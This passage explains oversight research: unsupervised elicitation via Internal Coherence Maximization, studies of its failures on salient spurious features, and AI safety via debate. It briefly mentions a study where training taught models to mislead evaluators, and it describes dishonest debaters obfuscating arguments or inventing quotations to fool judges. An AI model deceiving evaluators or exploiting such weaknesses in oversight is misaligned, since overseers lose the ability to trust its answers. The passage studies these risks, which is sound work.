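Another approach uses no human labels. If pretraining has already taught a model which statements are true, training might only need to bring this out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method for doing so at Anthropic. (Wen also led the disputed study in which training taught models to mislead evaluators.)

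Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of true/false labels that make sense together. It scores a set of labels by

U = α·P − I

P measures how well the labels predict one another. For each statement, the algorithm shows the pretrained model all the other statements with their labels and records the probability the model gives to this statement's label. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The term I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem both labeled true. Without I, the algorithm could get a high score by labeling every statement true. The weight α, unrelated to the α in the confidence reward, sets the balance between P and I.

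Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so the algorithm improves the set gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few statements, typically eight.
2. Pick another statement and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only with a probability that shrinks as the drop gets larger and the search goes on.
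5. Repeat, returning to statements that already have labels so that early mistakes can be corrected.

The developer then trains the model on the finished labels. Wen and colleagues compared the result with training on other labels, using Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The figures are accuracy on new examples:

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
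|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem right? | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (misconceptions test) | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The model's own labels came within about a point of correct ones, and they beat labels from ordinary annotators on the only task for which the table lists both. The researchers found this suspiciously good, so they repeated the work with the answers deleted from the data files, and one of them reproduced it with separate code.

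The blog task, guessing an author's gender, is the closest to the situation of a rater who knows less than the model. Five people who tried it were right only 60% of the time. Prompting the model with human labels failed to bring out its full ability, but the algorithm did so without being given any answers. However, guessing gender differs from knowing an obscure fact, and the two tasks about truth compared the algorithm with correct labels rather than labels from uninformed raters. The experiments therefore don't show how much the method would help where false alarms are common.

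Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a production model. They used the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that to train an assistant. That assistant did about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. Another reward model scored them, so the comparison is evidence about general quality but not much evidence about whether the assistant's factual claims were true.

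The method can only find a concept that already stands out to the model. To show this, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than chance, because the model didn't already associate good poems with the sun.

### When another pattern stands out more than the truth

Missing a preference for sunny poems is harmless, but the algorithm could also find a coherent pattern that isn't truth, which is more worrying. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to test whether this happens. In place of Internal Coherence Maximization, they used a related method that needs less compute. It labels examples in repeated rounds and had earlier produced labels of similar accuracy. They also tested several kinds of probe, as well as probes trained on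 easy questions with known answers.

In one test, the methods had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a math problem, after the researchers had added an irrelevant feature to one of them at random. The methods lost more accuracy when the feature stood out more to the model. Most lost more than 10 percentage points when the feature was a character in the prompt who agreed with one solution, less than 5 when it was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense.

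Another test used statements that a fact-checking website had rated and that each had a political leaning. Every method detected the leaning when the prompt was about it. But even when the prompt was about whether the statements were true, every method except one that combined many probes still sorted them mainly by political leaning.

The station question is vulnerable to the same failure. "Famous architects designed the well-known old buildings" is a coherent pattern, and labels that follow it predict one another well. If popular belief is more prominent in a model than what it has learned from a parish newsletter, the algorithm may settle on popular belief and reproduce the human simulator, even with no raters involved. The good result on the misconceptions test is somewhat reassuring because the algorithm favored the truth over popular error there, but the truth about famous misconceptions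 is also widely published.

Canavan and colleagues found two further problems. Real data is often lopsided, and most methods were poor at recognizing malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were harmless ones. The exception was a probe trained on easy, labeled comparisons of numbers, and it did better only with the larger of two models. The methods were also overconfident when given a mixture of math solutions and political opinions with no correct answer, assigning about as much confidence to the opinions as to the math. An unsupervised label for an unanswerable question may therefore look just as reliable as a well-founded one.

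The researchers acknowledge that the models were mostly small and some of the mixtures were artificial. Combining unsupervised methods with easy labeled examples helped in some cases, but not reliably. Their most serious point is that developers would most want these methods where nobody has correct labels to test them against. Developers would see no sign of a failure there, because labels that follow popular belief are just as consistent with each other as labels that follow the truth.

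### Whether debate can reveal an unfamiliar truth

In debate, a human still judges the answers but doesn't need to know which is correct. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and each earns a reward if the judge picks its side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), who proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, hoped it would be harder to lie than to expose a lie. The judge then only has to follow the argument until one side makes a claim the judge can check.

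For the station, the local architect's advocate might produce a scan of a signed drawing. Suppose a rater starts out 90% sure that the famous man designed it, which is odds of nine to one. Suppose also that such a drawing is 20 times more likely to exist if the local man was the architect. The odds then become 20 to 9 in his favor, or 69%, so the rater now favors the correct answer without having known it beforehand. But if the rater can't check the scan, and the other side produces an equally impressive forgery, the two cancel out and the rater remains 90% sure it was the famous man.

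Experiments support both points. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Debaters could quote the story, and the system confirmed which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some evidence they could trust. Without that check, a debater could make up a quotation.

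Raters who hold a false belief are harder to help than raters who hold no belief. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about subjects such as COVID-19. Some judges held mainstream views and others were skeptics, who initially misjudged many of the claims. Compared with advice from a single AI, debate raised accuracy by up to about 15% for the mainstream judges but only about 5% for the skeptics. In the DeepMind fact-checking study of the same year, a simple debate gave raters no measurable help, although nobody had trained that AI to debate.

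A small improvement can still matter for training, because the right answer only has to get more reward on average than the wrong one. Suppose raters approve the local architect's name 30% of the time and the famous one's 80%. If debate changes these figures to 60% and 50%, many raters are still wrong, but a model that has to name someone now gets more reward for correctly naming the local architect. If debate changes them only to 40% and 70%, training still teaches the model the wrong name, but more slowly.

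Debate also assumes that the honest side can win with reasonable effort. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can split a question into parts so difficult that the honest one can't find the flaw. It presents rules under which the honest side needs about as much computing power as its opponent, as long as the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in probability. But rules can't supply missing evidence. If the parish newsletter is gone and no drawing survives, the debater arguing for the local architect has only the model's word to offer a rater who has already heard of the other man.
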